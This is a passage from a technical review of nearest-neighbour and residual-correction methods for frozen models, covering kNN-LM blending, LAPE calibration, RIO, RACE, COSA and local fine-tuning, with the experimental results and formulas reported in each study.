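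When the datastore is the network's own training text, blending adds no new data, so it is not obvious why it helps. Xu, Alon and Neubig (2023) examined this in *Why do Nearest Neighbor Language Models Work?*, using a network whose perplexity on WikiText-103 fell from 21.75 to 19.17 with retrieval. They replaced the datastore with a second trained output layer. Its input was the internal representation that had served as the key, which comes from an earlier stage of the network than the ordinary output layer's input. Averaging the two layers' outputs recovered about 55% of the improvement from retrieval.

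More than half of the gain therefore came from combining two predictors with different views of the context, not from the stored examples themselves. Xu and colleagues also found that approximate search, which sometimes misses the true nearest neighbours, gave better results than exact search, possibly because it acts as a regulariser. Gains on source data are thus weak evidence that the neighbours contain information the network lacks.

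Blending tends to help weaker predictors more. Xu and colleagues found larger gains for smaller networks, and *Rethinking Nearest Neighbors for Visual Classification* (Jia, Chen and colleagues, 2021) found a similar pattern with images. On the standard ImageNet benchmark, blending raised the accuracy of one classifier from 76.0% to 76.4%, and that of a weaker one with the same architecture from 74.4% to 76.0%. Accuracy rose more, from 67.0% to 70.5%, on a group of tasks that involved counting objects in nature photographs.

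Researchers disagree about whether retrieval helps with rare words. Khandelwal and colleagues examined individual predictions, saw the clearest improvements on names, facts and near-copies of training sentences, and concluded that the method suits rare patterns. Nishida, Morishita and colleagues (2025), in *Long-Tail Crisis in Nearest Neighbor Language Models*, measured the effect by word frequency and found that retrieval mainly helped common tokens and did not improve the probabilities of rare ones.

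Liu and Kim (2026), in *Does Episodic Memory Help Close the Lexical Frequency Gap*, report gains with rare words on a different test. They gave language models pairs of sentences, one grammatical and one not, and counted how often the models gave the grammatical sentence the higher probability. They used 16 neighbours and a fixed weight of 0.25. For the larger of their two models, accuracy on relative clauses made of rare words rose from 41% to 70%. On subject–verb agreement, it rose from 71% to 83% with rare words but fell from 96% to 95% with common ones. The smaller model's accuracy on questions with common words fell from 92% to 88%.

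The two findings can both be true. Nishida and colleagues measured the probability of the rare word itself, while in Liu and Kim's grammar test the surrounding words are rare and the word that determines the result may be as common as "is" or "are". Liu and Kim also found that the benefit depended mostly on retrieving sentences with the same grammatical structure. Retrieval by word meaning alone usually did no better than no retrieval, and sometimes did much worse.

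### Reasoning and long texts

In *Great Memory, Shallow Reasoning*, Geng, Zhao and Rush (2024) tested two datastores with three language models of seven or eight billion parameters. One datastore held Wikipedia, news and reviews, and the other held mathematics textbooks. Each lowered perplexity on its own kind of text and raised it on the other kind. With Llama-2-7B, perplexity on Wikipedia fell from 10.63 to 9.74 with the matching datastore but rose to 11.33 with the textbooks. Even when a datastore lowers perplexity, the model does not necessarily give better answers.

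Blending often helped a little on simple classification tasks, such as telling positive reviews from negative ones, but it usually hurt on reasoning tasks. Llama-2-7B solved 14.8% of a set of school mathematics problems on its own, 13.5% with the textbooks and 12.1% with the general datastore. The differences were smaller for the stronger Llama-3-8B, which solved 45.7%, 45.6% and 44.3% respectively.

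One question asked for an actor who had starred in *Stargate SG-1* and made a guest appearance in *Twin Peaks*. The two facts were in separate Wikipedia paragraphs. The retrieved contexts were similar to the question, but their labels were names of *Stargate* actors, which answered only half of it. To see how much improved retrieval could help, Geng and colleagues forced the correct answer into the set of neighbours. Accuracy on HotpotQA, a set of questions that combine several facts, rose from 25.1% to 49.9%. Even when the correct token is among the neighbours, the plausible wrong ones can together outweigh it.

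Blending can lower perplexity without improving long generated texts. *kNN-LM Does Not Improve Open-ended Text Generation* (2023) compared continuations written by a small language model with and without retrieval. Retrieval lowered the perplexity on human-written text from 14.8 to 12.6, but three professional editors preferred the retrieval version only 49% of the time. Blending had raised the probability of the correct token at 42% of positions and lowered it at 58%. The average log loss still fell because blending can increase the loss at each position by only a limited amount, so a few large improvements outweighed many small losses. In a long passage, however, the many slightly worse predictions can cancel the benefit of the few much better ones.

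As the generated text grew longer, the neighbours' distribution also became more diffuse, and it did so faster than the network's. The study attributes this to differences between the model's own writing and the human-written contexts in the datastore. On this account, generation itself causes a covariate shift, and retrieval was more sensitive to it here than the network was.

### Fixed and input-dependent weights

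A fixed $\lambda$ gives the neighbours the same influence whether they are almost identical to the test input or have little to do with it. To measure how much this hurts performance, Xu and colleagues switched, for each token, to whichever of the two distributions gave the correct token a higher probability. This lowered the perplexity from 19.17 to 14.23. No real system can do this, since it would need to know the correct token in advance, but the result shows that there is a lot to gain from choosing the weight well.

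The proposed methods differ in the evidence they use:

- *Efficient Nearest Neighbor Language Models* (2021) trains a small network to predict the weight from the context. The system can then skip retrieval altogether where it would not help, which also saves time.
- *You can't pick your neighbors, or can you?* (2022) sorts test inputs into groups by how similar their neighbours are, and tunes a separate weight for each group.
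- *kNN-Adapter* (2023) computes the weight from both the neighbours and the network's own distribution. One version assigns a separate weight to each token in the vocabulary.
- *Simple and Scalable Nearest Neighbor Machine Translation* (2023) sets the weight according to distance and searches only a small datastore built during use. It reports translations as good as those of earlier versions of kNN-MT, or better.

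*Semantic Smoothing for Language Models via Distribution Estimation and Embeddings* (2026) derived weights from bounds on the expected error of pooling statistics from similar contexts. The method does not retrieve individual neighbours at test time.

An adaptive rule has more parameters to fit, and even a single weight can overfit. Jia and colleagues tuned a single weight on validation images and sometimes saw an improvement that disappeared on the test set. Covariate shift makes tuning harder. The best weight on Wikipedia, 0.25, would have been too low for books, and finding the better value of 0.65 required labelled text from the target domain.

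### Local Adaptive Probability Estimation

In *Residual Calibration via Local Feature-Space Refinement*, Wang, Yu and Ming (2026) choose the blending weight and the number of neighbours separately for each test input. Their method, Local Adaptive Probability Estimation (LAPE), aims to make classifiers well calibrated. When a calibrated classifier makes predictions with 80% confidence, for example, 80% of them are correct. Neural networks are often overconfident, and the usual remedy is to fit a simple adjustment, a calibrator, on labelled examples that the network did not train on. Temperature scaling, the best-known calibrator, divides all of the network's raw scores by one constant.

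Such a calibrator uses only the scores, so two inputs with the same scores get the same adjustment, even if the network is overconfident around one and underconfident around the other. LAPE starts from the calibrator's probabilities, $\pi(c;x)$ for class $c$, and adjusts them with the labels of nearby calibration examples. This is label blending, despite the word "residual" in the paper's title, because the method averages the neighbours' labels and not their residuals.

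The local label frequency among $k$ neighbours is

$$\tilde p(c;x)=\frac{n_c+1/C}{k+1},$$

where $n_c$ counts the neighbours in class $c$ and $C$ is the number of classes. The added $1/C$ prevents probabilities of zero. The final prediction is

$$\hat p(c;x)=(1-\lambda)\,\pi(c;x)+\lambda\,\tilde p(c;x).$$

To choose $k$ and $\lambda$, LAPE checks how well each candidate pair would have predicted the neighbours themselves. It leaves out neighbour $i$, computes the local frequency $\tilde p_{-i}$ from the others, blends it with the calibrator's output at $x_i$ and records the log loss on the known label $y_i$. The chosen pair minimises

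$$\sum_{i\in N_k(x)}-v_i\,\log\Bigl[(1-\lambda)\,\pi(y_i;x_i)+\lambda\,\tilde p_{-i}(y_i;x_i)\Bigr].$$

The weights $v_i$ sum to 1 and decrease with each neighbour's squared distance from the test input. With $n$ calibration examples, the number of neighbours $k$ ranges from about $\sqrt n/10$ to $\sqrt n/2$. For 2,000 examples, $k$ is between 4 and 22.

Suppose there are two classes and the calibrator gives class 1 a probability of 0.4 at the test input and at all eight of its neighbours. If six of the neighbours belong to class 1 and all eight count equally, the local frequency is $6.5/9=0.72$. Its best weight is about 0.74, which raises the final probability to 0.64. If only four belong to class 1, the best weight is zero and the probability stays at 0.4, because an even split among eight examples is weak evidence against 0.4. *Chain of Operators* also leaves out one example at a time,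 but LAPE chooses the weight separately for each test input.

Wang and colleagues proved that LAPE's probabilities converge to the true ones as the calibration set grows. The proof relies on the convergence of the estimate from the neighbours alone ($\lambda=1$). It assumes that the representation preserves everything about the input that affects the label, and that the calibration examples and the test input come from the same distribution. As stated, the theorem therefore doesn't cover the case where the calibration examples come from the source and the test inputs from the target.

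LAPE also fits the calibrator on the calibration set, so it uses cross-fitting to get each example's starting probabilities from a calibrator fitted without that example's label. This takes little compute because the network stays frozen. In one test with 200 labelled examples, the calibrator was a decision tree, which overfits easily. Reusing the same examples gave a log loss of 1.388, splitting them in half gave 0.620, and five-fold cross-fitting gave 0.595.

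### Local frequencies against the network's probabilities

Local label frequencies are not better than the network's probabilities everywhere. Wang and colleagues showed this in a simulation with 100-dimensional inputs, two classes and known true probabilities. They drew 2,000 examples each for training, calibration and testing from the same distribution, and repeated the experiment ten times. For each test input, they compared the network's softmax probabilities with the label frequencies among the 50 nearest calibration examples.

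| Test inputs | Mean error of softmax | Mean error of local frequency |
|---|---|---|
| True probability between 0.35 and 0.65 | 0.107 | 0.097 |
| All | 0.094 | 0.106 |

The local frequencies did slightly better near the class boundary, by about as much as results vary between runs, and worse overall. This is probably because 50 neighbours in a space with many dimensions cover a wide area, so the average of their labels tends towards one half. That adds little error where the true probability is close to one half, but more where one class is nearly certain.

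The simulation also shows why the calibration set should exclude examples used to train the network. In the raw inputs, the two classes were equally far apart in the training and calibration sets. In the learned representation, the distance between the class averages was 3.66 for training examples but 2.98 for calibration examples. Neighbours taken from the training set would have made the classes look more distinct than they are.

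Wang and colleagues tested the adaptive weights in another simulation, which divided the inputs into a region where the network's probabilities were poor (log loss 0.302) and one where they were good (0.047). A fixed weight of 0.8 with 30 neighbours reduced the loss in the poor region to 0.077 but raised it to 0.316 in the good one, so the overall result was worse than with no correction. LAPE reduced the loss in the poor region to 0.030 and left the good region at 0.047. They built this example to favour adaptive weights, but it shows that a fixed weight can worsen predictions where the network is already accurate.

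The amount of calibration data mattered most when LAPE started from the network's raw output. In one experiment, LAPE raised the log loss from 0.121 to 0.128 with a tenth of the data but lowered it to 0.074 with all of it. When LAPE started from a calibrator's output, it helped with every amount of data tested. In another test, its improvement over temperature scaling shrank from 3.6% with 10 input dimensions to 1.7% with 200. On real tabular and image data, it lowered the log loss in most cases, though hardly at all on a financial fraud dataset.

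### LAPE under covariate shift

Wang and colleagues tested LAPE under two kinds of shift, and in both they drew the labelled calibration examples from the *target* distribution. The results therefore show how well LAPE works with labelled points from the shifted region, but not how well it would work with the original training set.

In a simulation, the network was trained on easy examples from the source, then calibrated and tested on the full target at two levels of shift. A test with real images used a frozen network pretrained on ImageNet, with a linear classifier trained on top using clean pictures from CIFAR-10, a dataset of small photographs in ten classes. This model was then calibrated and tested on CIFAR-10-C, which contains corrupted versions of such pictures, at three levels of added noise.

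The table shows the percentage improvement from adding LAPE to four starting points. In each cell, the first number is for the log loss and the second is for the expected calibration error, the average gap between confidence and accuracy. A negative number means LAPE made that metric worse. Vector scaling adjusts each class separately, and Dirichlet calibration also lets the classes influence one another.

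| Starting point | Simulation, shift 0.4 | Simulation, shift 1.2 | Images, noise level 1 | Images, noise level 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Raw network | +3.8 / +15.6 | +4.5 / +31.2 | +39.2 / +87.1 | +67.3 / +89.1 |
| Temperature scaling | +1.8 / +9.4 | +1.5 / +4.6 | +17.4 / −109.9 | +26.9 / −388.3 |
| Vector scaling | +1.3 / −3.1 | +1.1 / +14.6 | +2.6 / −83.0 | +15.8 / −339.1 |
| Dirichlet calibration | +1.4 / −9.0 | +1.7 / +5.8 | +1.5 / −45.5 | +9.2 / −126.8 |

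In the simulation, LAPE lowered the log loss for all eight starting points that Wang and colleagues tried, mostly by a few per cent. The improvement was greater at the larger shift for four starting points and smaller for the other four, which included temperature scaling and vector scaling, although the paper says that the improvements grew with the shift. LAPE increased the calibration error for three starting points at the smaller shift and for one at the larger.

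The gains were larger on images, where log loss and accuracy improved in all 36 combinations of starting point and noise level. At the highest noise level, adding LAPE to temperature scaling raised accuracy by 152% of its previous value. However, temperature scaling cannot change which class ranks first, so it could not use the labelled noisy images to correct wrong answers. Adding LAPE to Dirichlet calibration, which can change the top class, raised accuracy by only 18%. Much of the apparent benefit of the neighbours therefore came from having labels for noisy images, which a more flexible calibrator could also use.

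The method was meant to reduce the calibration error, but increased it in 28 of the 36 combinations, in the worst case to more than five times its original value. This is probably because averaging two distributions that favour different classes lowers the highest probability. If the blend also picks the right class more often, its predictions are less confident than their accuracy warrants. The log loss can still improve, because it falls when the correct class gets a higher probability, even if the confidence is too low.

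## Adding back the errors made on neighbours

Residual correction began in statistics. In 1977 John Tukey described a procedure called twicing, which smooths the data, smooths the residuals, and adds the second result to the first. Suppose $y=x^2$ without noise, and the smoother predicts the average label of all points within a distance $h$. The curve bends upwards, so this average is too high by $h^2/3$ wherever the window fits inside the data. The residuals there equal $-h^2/3$, and adding their average to the first prediction gives exactly $x^2$.

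*Recursive Bias Estimation and $L_2$ Boosting* (2008) gives the general argument. Write $Sy$ for the result of smoothing the labels $y$. On average, the residual at each point equals the smoother's bias with the sign reversed, so the smoothed residuals estimate how much to add:

$$\hat y=Sy+S(y-Sy).$$

*Transformer Meets Twicing* (2025) proves that, for a kernel smoother with window width $h$, adding back the errors once shrinks the main part of the bias from order $h^2$ to order $h^4$. Further rounds can reduce it more. In *Bias Reduction for Local Polynomial Derivative Estimation*, Chang and Braun (2026) found that each extra round shrinks the bias by another factor of $h^2$ when estimating a curve's slope. Repetition also makes the estimate noisier. With the moving average above, a second pass raises the variance by two thirds, and each further pass raises it again.

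Twicing achieves nothing if the smoother is a least-squares fit, because a straight line fitted to the residuals of a straight-line fit is zero everywhere. The second fit must be able to capture structure that the first one missed. In residual correction, the first fit is the network, and the second is made from the network's errors on neighbouring training points.

### Why the shape of the residual matters

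*Parametrically Guided Non‐parametric Regression* (Glad, 1998) replaced the first smoothing step with a parametric model, which has a fixed form such as a straight line. A flexible smoother then only has to correct that model. Glad's correction multiplies the model's output by a smoothed ratio of labels to outputs. *Local quasi-likelihood with a parametric guide* (2009) also covers the additive version, which is residual correction with a parametric model in place of the network.

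The central result concerns bias. If the neighbours lie evenly within a distance $h$ on both sides of $x$, then for small $h$ the two kinds of average miss by about

$$\underbrace{\frac{h^2}{6}\,\mu''(x)}_{\text{averaging labels}}\qquad\text{and}\qquad\underbrace{\frac{h^2}{6}\,\bigl(\mu''(x)-f''(x)\bigr)}_{\text{averaging residuals}},$$

where two primes denote the second derivative, or curvature. For a fixed $f$, the noise is the same in both cases. The target can therefore be as curved as it likes, provided that the frozen predictor has nearly the same curvature. A network that is wrong by a large but slowly changing amount leaves the neighbours an easy problem.

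The straight line in the running example has no curvature, which is why averaging labels and averaging residuals gave the same error at $x=0.95$.

A bad fit can make the residual harder to estimate than the original function. Suppose that a network reproduces $x^2$ except for a ripple 0.02 high that repeats every 0.1. Its error never exceeds 0.02, but its residual is up to 40 times as curved as $x^2$. Over a window 0.1 wide, the positive and negative residuals cancel, so the correction leaves an error of 0.02 at the top of each ripple. Averaging the labels over the same window would give an error of only 0.0008. In general, averaging residuals gives a smaller bias than averaging labels if $f$ curves in the same direction as $\mu$ and less than twice as much.

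*Multiplicative Bias Corrected Nonparametric Smoothers* (2009) tested Glad's method with three parametric models as guides and found that its performance clearly depended on which one it used.

### Fitting a Gaussian process to the residuals

RIO, the method Qiu and colleagues used in the experiments described earlier, replaces the simple average of residuals with a Gaussian process. A Gaussian process is a probability distribution over functions in which the values at any finite set of points are jointly normal. A formula called the kernel gives the covariance between the values at any two points. If the kernel assigns a high covariance to two nearby points, a residual observed at one is evidence about the residual at the other.

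RIO's name stands for residual estimation with an input/output kernel. Its kernel has one term for the distance between inputs and another for the distance between the network's outputs:

$$k(x,x')=a^2\exp\Bigl(-\frac{\lVert x-x'\rVert^2}{2\ell^2}\Bigr)+b^2\exp\Bigl(-\frac{(f(x)-f(x'))^2}{2m^2}\Bigr).$$

Two inputs can therefore count as similar because they lie close together or because the network gives them similar predictions. The output term is useful if, for instance, the network runs too low whenever it predicts a high value. The predicted residual is

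$$\hat r(x)=\mathbf k^\top(K+\sigma^2I)^{-1}\mathbf r,$$

where $\mathbf r$ lists the stored residuals, $\mathbf k$ their covariances with the residual at $x$, and $K$ their covariances with one another. This is a weighted sum over all stored points, in which dissimilar points usually count for little. The process also returns a variance, which gives an error bar for the corrected prediction. RIO sets the constants $a$, $b$, $\ell$, $m$ and $\sigma$ to the values that make the observed residuals most probable.

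The formula also determines how strongly to correct. If $k$ stored points all lie at the test input and the true residual has a typical squared size of $v$, their total weight is $v/(v+\sigma^2/k)$. With $v=0.0144$, $\sigma^2=0.04$ and ten points, the weight is 0.78, which matches the best strength found earlier for ten neighbours at $x=0.95$. If the kernel assigns zero covariance between the test input and every stored point, the predicted residual is zero and the network's output is left unchanged.

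Qiu and colleagues proved a theorem on the advantage of fitting residuals. It makes three main assumptions:

- The true function is a sum of two independent parts. The first follows a Gaussian process with the kernel that the method uses.
- The second part, $g$, is invisible to the Gaussian process, in the sense that adding it to the training labels changes the predictions by less than a small amount $\varepsilon$. A function that jumps up and down between very close points is an example, because a smooth kernel averages the jumps away.
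- The network's residual has the same structure. Its learnable part follows the original process, with a variance scaled by a factor above 0 and at most 1. Its other part, $r_g$, consists of whatever the network missed of $g$ and any false complexity it added.

Let $E_{\text{GP}}$, $E_{\text{NN}}$ and $E_{\text{both}}$ be the expected squared errors of the process fitted to labels, the network alone and the corrected network. As $\varepsilon$ goes to zero,

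$$E_{\text{GP}}-E_{\text{both}}\ \ge\ \mathbb E[g^2]-\mathbb E[r_g^2]\qquad\text{and}\qquad E_{\text{NN}}-E_{\text{both}}>0 .$$

The first inequality guarantees an advantage over fitting the labels only if the network captured more of $g$ than it added in errors. The second inequality is less impressive than it looks, because the third assumption already requires the network's remaining error to be exactly the kind that the process can learn. A network that has memorised its training labels violates that assumption, since its stored residuals are zero. The theorem doesn't cover a shift in the inputs.

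In the 2019 experiments, RIO had the lowest error, or tied for it, on 10 of the 12 regression datasets. The tests also separated the benefit of fitting residuals from the benefit of the output term. On a dataset about the water resistance of sailing yachts, the network alone had a root mean squared error of 2.30, and the variants of the Gaussian process had these errors:

| Fitted to | Input term only | Output term only | Both terms |
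|---|---|---|---|
| Labels | 4.42 | 1.86 | 1.58 |
| Residuals | 2.03 | 1.88 | 1.46 |

When the kernel used only the inputs, fitting residuals instead of labels cut the error by more than half. The choice mattered much less once the kernel also included the network's output. On a dataset with almost 400 input variables, an ordinary Gaussian process had an error of 52.07, compared with 0.88 for RIO.

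### Correcting stronger networks

A better network leaves less for the neighbours to correct. Shmalo (2026), in *Neural means and kernel corrections for operator learning*, tested how much is left when the network is already close to the best published results. One task was to predict the stress at 1,681 points of an elastic plate from the load along its top edge, with labels from a numerical simulation. The procedure has three steps:

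1. Train one or more networks and, if there are several, average their outputs with weights chosen on held-out examples. This average is the "neural mean" of the title.
2. Compute its residuals at the 19,000 training examples.
3. Fit the residuals with kernel ridge regression, whose prediction has the same form as the Gaussian process formula above, and add the result to the neural mean.

The exact fit with all 19,000 examples took 24 seconds on a laptop.

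Shmalo measured how much the kernel had to fit with a squared norm that grows with both the size and the roughness of a function. This norm was 271 times smaller for the residuals than for the stress fields themselves. The residuals' smaller size is enough to explain the drop, so it doesn't support Shmalo's conclusion that they are smoother. The average error was about 4.6% of the stress, and shrinking any function to 4.6% of its size without changing its shape makes its squared norm about 470 times smaller. Because the norm fell by less than that, the residuals were rougher for their size than the stress fields.

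The drop is still useful, because Shmalo proved that the error after correction is at most the residual's norm times a factor that depends only on the kernel and the positions of the stored points. That factor is largest far from the stored points. Fitting residuals made the norm about 16 times smaller (the square root of 271). The factor was almost useless for predicting individual errors, since its correlation with them was 0.08.

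The correction lowered a single network's test error from 4.86% to 4.55%. The kernel alone had an error of 5.19%. When Shmalo combined several kinds of network with the kernel's own predictions, the error was 4.58% before the correction and 4.55% after it. Most of the gain was therefore possible without using residuals.

Shmalo attributes the remaining error mainly to the labels. The errors of different kinds of network had correlations of 0.86 to 0.96, and the errors they shared were largest at two corners of the plate, where the simulation is least accurate. Enlarging the training set from 8,500 to 19,000 examples left the single network's error at 4.86%. This evidence is indirect because Shmalo did not rerun the simulation at a higher resolution. The correction also relied on training residuals, which memorisation can shrink, so held-out residuals might have revealed more.

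On another task, using the state of the atmosphere to predict the light spectrum that a satellite measures, the raw inputs were a poor guide to similarity. In one band of wavelengths, the network had an error of 3.99% and the kernel on raw inputs had an error of 40%. Averaging a weak predictor with a strong one lowers the squared error only if the correlation between their errors is below the ratio of the strong one's error to the weak one's. Here the correlation was 0.14 and the ratio was 0.10, so Shmalo dropped the raw-input kernel. When the same kernel was fitted directly to the labels using the network's representation, its error was 3.82%, slightly lower than that of the network's own output. In both tasks, the test inputs came from the same distribution as the training inputs.

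### How RACE builds a correction

RACE, the forecasting method of Shi and colleagues, puts more effort into deciding which residuals to use. Each input is a series of 512 past measurements, and the label is the next 64. The datastore holds earlier stretches of data whose continuations are already known, with the frozen model's residuals on them. For each new forecast, RACE works as follows:

1. Join the 512 past values to the model's forecast, standardise the result using the mean and spread of the past values, and find the 60 stored stretches closest to it.
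2. Adjust the neighbours' residuals for differences in scale.
3. Remove neighbours whose residuals conflict with the rest.
4. Average the remaining residuals, separately for each of the 64 future steps.
5. Use the classifier described earlier, called the gate, to decide whether to add this average to the forecast.

Including the forecast in the search serves the same purpose as RIO's output term, because a residual depends on both the model's prediction and the actual outcome. When Shi and colleagues searched by past values alone, the average reduction in squared error on blood-glucose data fell from 21.3% to 16.5%.

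For the adjustment in step 2, let $s_i$ and $s_q$ be the average absolute values of the neighbour's past and the query's past. The neighbour's residual $r_i$ becomes

$$s_q\cdot\frac{r_i}{s_i}\cdot\operatorname{clip}\Bigl(\frac{s_i}{s_q},\ \tfrac14,\ 4\Bigr),$$

where "clip" replaces any ratio below ¼ with ¼ and any ratio above 4 with 4. If the two scales are within a factor of four, everything cancels and the residual stays as it was. Suppose instead that a server with an average load of 1,000 is a neighbour of one with an average load of 50. A residual of 100 then counts as only 20, so a very large series can't swamp the correction for a small one.

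Step 3 compares each neighbour's residuals with the average of all the neighbours' residuals. It measures how far they lie above or below this average overall (the offset) and how much they fluctuate around that offset. RACE drops a neighbour if its offset is more than 2.5 robust standard deviations from the typical value in either direction, or if its fluctuation is more than 2.5 above the typical value. It always keeps at least half of the neighbours.

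The gate uses 30 summary numbers to decide whether to apply the correction, with a threshold set on data from after its training period. Like LAPE, it decides separately for each test input, but it learns its rule from past forecasts, whereas LAPE tests candidate settings on the neighbours. The version without the gate, which Shi and colleagues call RACE-TF, needs no training.

### Four forecasting models in two domains

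They applied RACE to four general-purpose forecasting models. For glucose, the test series came from a public collection of data from patients with type 2 diabetes in Shanghai, and all the neighbours came from four other, private collections. For web and cloud-computing workloads, the datastore held the earlier part of ten datasets, and the test used the last tenth of each series. The table gives the percentage reduction in mean squared error, then in mean absolute error. A negative number means the error rose.

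| Model | Glucose, RACE-TF | Glucose, with gate | Workloads, RACE-TF | Workloads, with gate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chronos-2 | 20.8 / 10.5 | 20.8 / 10.7 | 1.2 / 0.1 | 1.0 / 1.1 |
| Chronos-Bolt | 22.6 / 12.8 | 22.8 / 12.9 | 1.8 / 1.0 | 1.6 / 1.8 |
| TimesFM-2.5 | 19.7 / 9.8 | 19.7 / 9.9 | 2.3 / 0.8 | 2.0 / 1.7 |
| Toto-2.0 | 22.2 / 11.3 | 22.0 / 11.3 | 1.3 / −0.1 | 1.0 / 1.0 |

On glucose, the correction lowered the squared error of 66–70% of forecasts, and the gate had little effect because it let through more than 90% of corrections. On workloads, the correction helped only 38–40% of forecasts. The gate let through 39–52% of the corrections there, which lowered the absolute error but slightly raised the squared error. Of the corrections it let through, 43–47% did not lower the squared error.

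The gate mattered most for forecasts that were already good. Shi and colleagues sorted the workload forecasts into fifths by the size of the frozen model's error and expressed changes in error relative to each dataset's mean squared error. Without the gate, the correction raised the error in the four easier fifths by 18% to 89% and lowered it in the hardest fifth by 29% to 48%. With the gate, the error rose by at most 2.2% in the easier fifths and fell by 55% to 61% in the hardest. The break-even condition predicts this pattern.

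Averages over a whole domain also hide failures on particular datasets. With the gate, squared error fell in 26 of the 40 combinations of ten workload datasets and four models, but absolute error fell in only 17. In a broader test on 34 public datasets, chosen without regard to whether they contained closely related series, squared error fell by an average of 2.1% and absolute error by 0.7%.

When Shi and colleagues replaced the local average of the neighbours' residuals with a single average for all inputs, the reduction in squared error on glucose fell from 21.3% to 3.8%, even with the gate. The frozen models' errors therefore varied from one situation to another, and a constant adjustment couldn't remove them. With 10 neighbours the reduction was 14.3%, and with 30 it was 20.1%. On workloads, searching only the dataset that the test series came from turned a 1.4% reduction in squared error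 into a 0.3% increase. Restricting the datastore to data that looks relevant can exclude useful neighbours.

More flexible corrections did not help consistently. A small network trained to compute the correction from the same neighbours lowered squared error on glucose by 26.6%, more than RACE did, but raised absolute error on workloads by 6.5%. Fine-tuning TS-RAG, another retrieval method, for Chronos-Bolt lowered absolute error on glucose by 14.5%, compared with 12.9% for RACE, but raised squared error on workloads by 20.7%.

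Shi and colleagues also trained the gate on one forecasting model and used it with each of the others. They did not retrain the gate or change its threshold, and each target model kept its own residuals. The error fell in all 72 comparisons with the frozen models, which covered both domains and three error measures. Most of the improvement comes from the neighbours' residuals, because RACE-TF already improved most of these results without a gate. On average, the transferred gate made the reduction in absolute error about half a percentage point larger and the reduction in squared error 0.16 points smaller. It did almost as well as a gate trained on the target model, which suggests that the signs of a bad correction are similar across models.

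These experiments don't test covariate shift alone, because the labelling rule $p(y\mid x)$ can also change in a time series. If a patient starts a new medicine, the same 512 readings may be followed by a different set of 64. Two patients with identical readings may also respond differently to the same meal. The series don't record these causes, so the experiments can't separate an unusual mix of inputs from a change in the labelling rule. Either way, the gains show that frozen models repeat their errors in similar situations.

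### Correcting from recent errors

If the rule has changed recently, old neighbours may be less useful than the model's latest errors. Im and Kwon (2026), in *COSA*, correct a frozen forecaster from those errors without searching for similar cases. Their method adds a small linear layer after the forecaster. If $\hat y$ is the frozen forecast and $c$ lists averages of recently observed values, the corrected forecast is

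$$\hat y+\tanh(g)\,\bigl(W[\hat y,c]+b\bigr).$$

The factor $\tanh(g)$, which lies between −1 and 1, limits the strength of the correction. The standard version of COSA takes up to three gradient steps on $W$, $b$ and $g$ to reduce the squared error on the 48 latest forecasts whose outcomes are known. It then applies the same layer to all forecasts until the next update. RACE's gate, in contrast, stays fixed after training and computes a separate output for each input.

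Im and Kwon tested COSA with six forecasters on six datasets of electrical-transformer readings, exchange rates and weather. It lowered the mean squared error by 14–17% on average, and by more for longer forecasts. With one forecaster, the reduction was 3% for hourly transformer readings 96 steps ahead and 60% for exchange rates 720 steps ahead. COSA can learn from a forecast only after its complete outcome is known, which takes 720 steps for the longest forecasts. Its error reductions aren't comparable with RACE's because the two papers used different data and models.

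The running example shows where each approach fails. Suppose that recent inputs were all near 0.5, where the line is too high by 0.083, and that the next input is 0.95. A constant correction learned from the recent errors would lower the prediction from 0.783 to 0.700, although the truth is 0.9025. Stored neighbours of 0.95 would raise it to about 0.903. If the rule then changes so that every label falls by 0.2, the truth at 0.95 becomes 0.7025. Neighbours stored before the change would still raise the prediction to 0.903, increasing the error from 0.08 without correction to 0.20. Errors made at similar inputs since the change would correctly lower the prediction.

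## Fine-tuning a temporary copy of the model on neighbours

Label blending and residual correction change only the network's output. Neighbour fine-tuning instead changes the weights of a temporary copy.

### Local learning before large models

In 1979 William Cleveland described locally weighted regression, which fits a new straight line for every test input and gives nearby training points more weight. Atkeson (1997) reviewed this family of methods in *Locally Weighted Learning*. In the running example, the least-squares line through noiseless neighbours spread over $[0.9,1]$ is $1.9x-0.902$, the same line that importance weighting produced. Its error is 0.002 at $x=1$ and 0.022 at $x=1.1$, compared with 0.047 and 0.157 for residual correction.

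Label noise reverses this ranking. With ten neighbours and a noise variance of 0.04, noise adds 0.016 to the local line's expected squared error at $x=1$ and 0.11 at $x=1.1$. It adds only 0.004 to the expected squared error of an average of ten residuals. At $x=1.1$ the local line is then worse than no correction, which has a squared error of 0.077, because ten noisy points on a short interval give a poor estimate of the slope. A network has far more parameters than a line, so the methods below all limit how much fine-tuning on the neighbours can change it.

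Vapnik, in *Principles of Risk Minimization for Learning Theory*, put local methods into a common form. For a test input $x_0$, choose the parameters $w$ that minimise

$$\sum_i K(x_i-x_0,\,b)\;L\bigl(y_i,\,f(x_i,w)\bigr),$$

where $L$ is the loss and $K$ gives more weight to points within a distance of about $b$. If $f$ can only be a constant and the loss is squared error, the solution is a weighted average of the neighbours' labels. Nearest-neighbour prediction is therefore the simplest kind of local fit, and fine-tuning a network replaces the constant with something richer.

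Léon Bottou and Vapnik applied this to a neural network in work published in 1992. They trained a five-layer network on 9,709 images of digits from US mail. For each test image, they found the training images with the most similar pixels and retrained only the network's last layer on those neighbours. The error on 2,007 test images fell from 5.1% to 3.3%. Two other ways of regularising the same network had reached 4.1% and 3.95%, and people misread about 2.5% of the images. The neighbours came from the network's own training set, so the gain didn't depend on new data. In *Locally Regularized Learning Systems*, Bottou recalls that the algorithm was "quite slow" and that a colleague's method reached 2.5% error three months later.

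*SVM-KNN* (Zhang, Berg and colleagues, 2006) trains a support vector machine, a classifier that separates classes by the widest possible gap, on the neighbours of each test image. It uses no pre-trained network. *Can Boosting with SVM as Week Learners Help?* (2016) describes two shortcuts. If all the neighbours have the same label, the method returns that label without training, and a distance that is quick to compute can narrow down the candidates before a slower one picks the neighbours. On Caltech-101, a set of photographs of everyday objects and animals, SVM-KNN classified 59% of images correctly with 15 training images per class and 66% with 30.

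Memory-based parameter adaptation is closer to current practice. Sprechmann, Jayakumar and colleagues (2018), in *Memory-based Parameter Adaptation*, store each example's representation $h_i$ with its label and retrain only the output layers, whose trained weights are $\theta$. For each test input, the method takes a few gradient steps towards the weights $\theta'$ that minimise

$$-\sum_{i} w_i\log p(y_i\mid h_i,\theta')+\frac{1}{2a}\lVert\theta'-\theta\rVert^2 .$$

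The weights $w_i$ favour closer neighbours. The second term pulls the copy back towards the trained network, and a smaller $a$ pulls harder.

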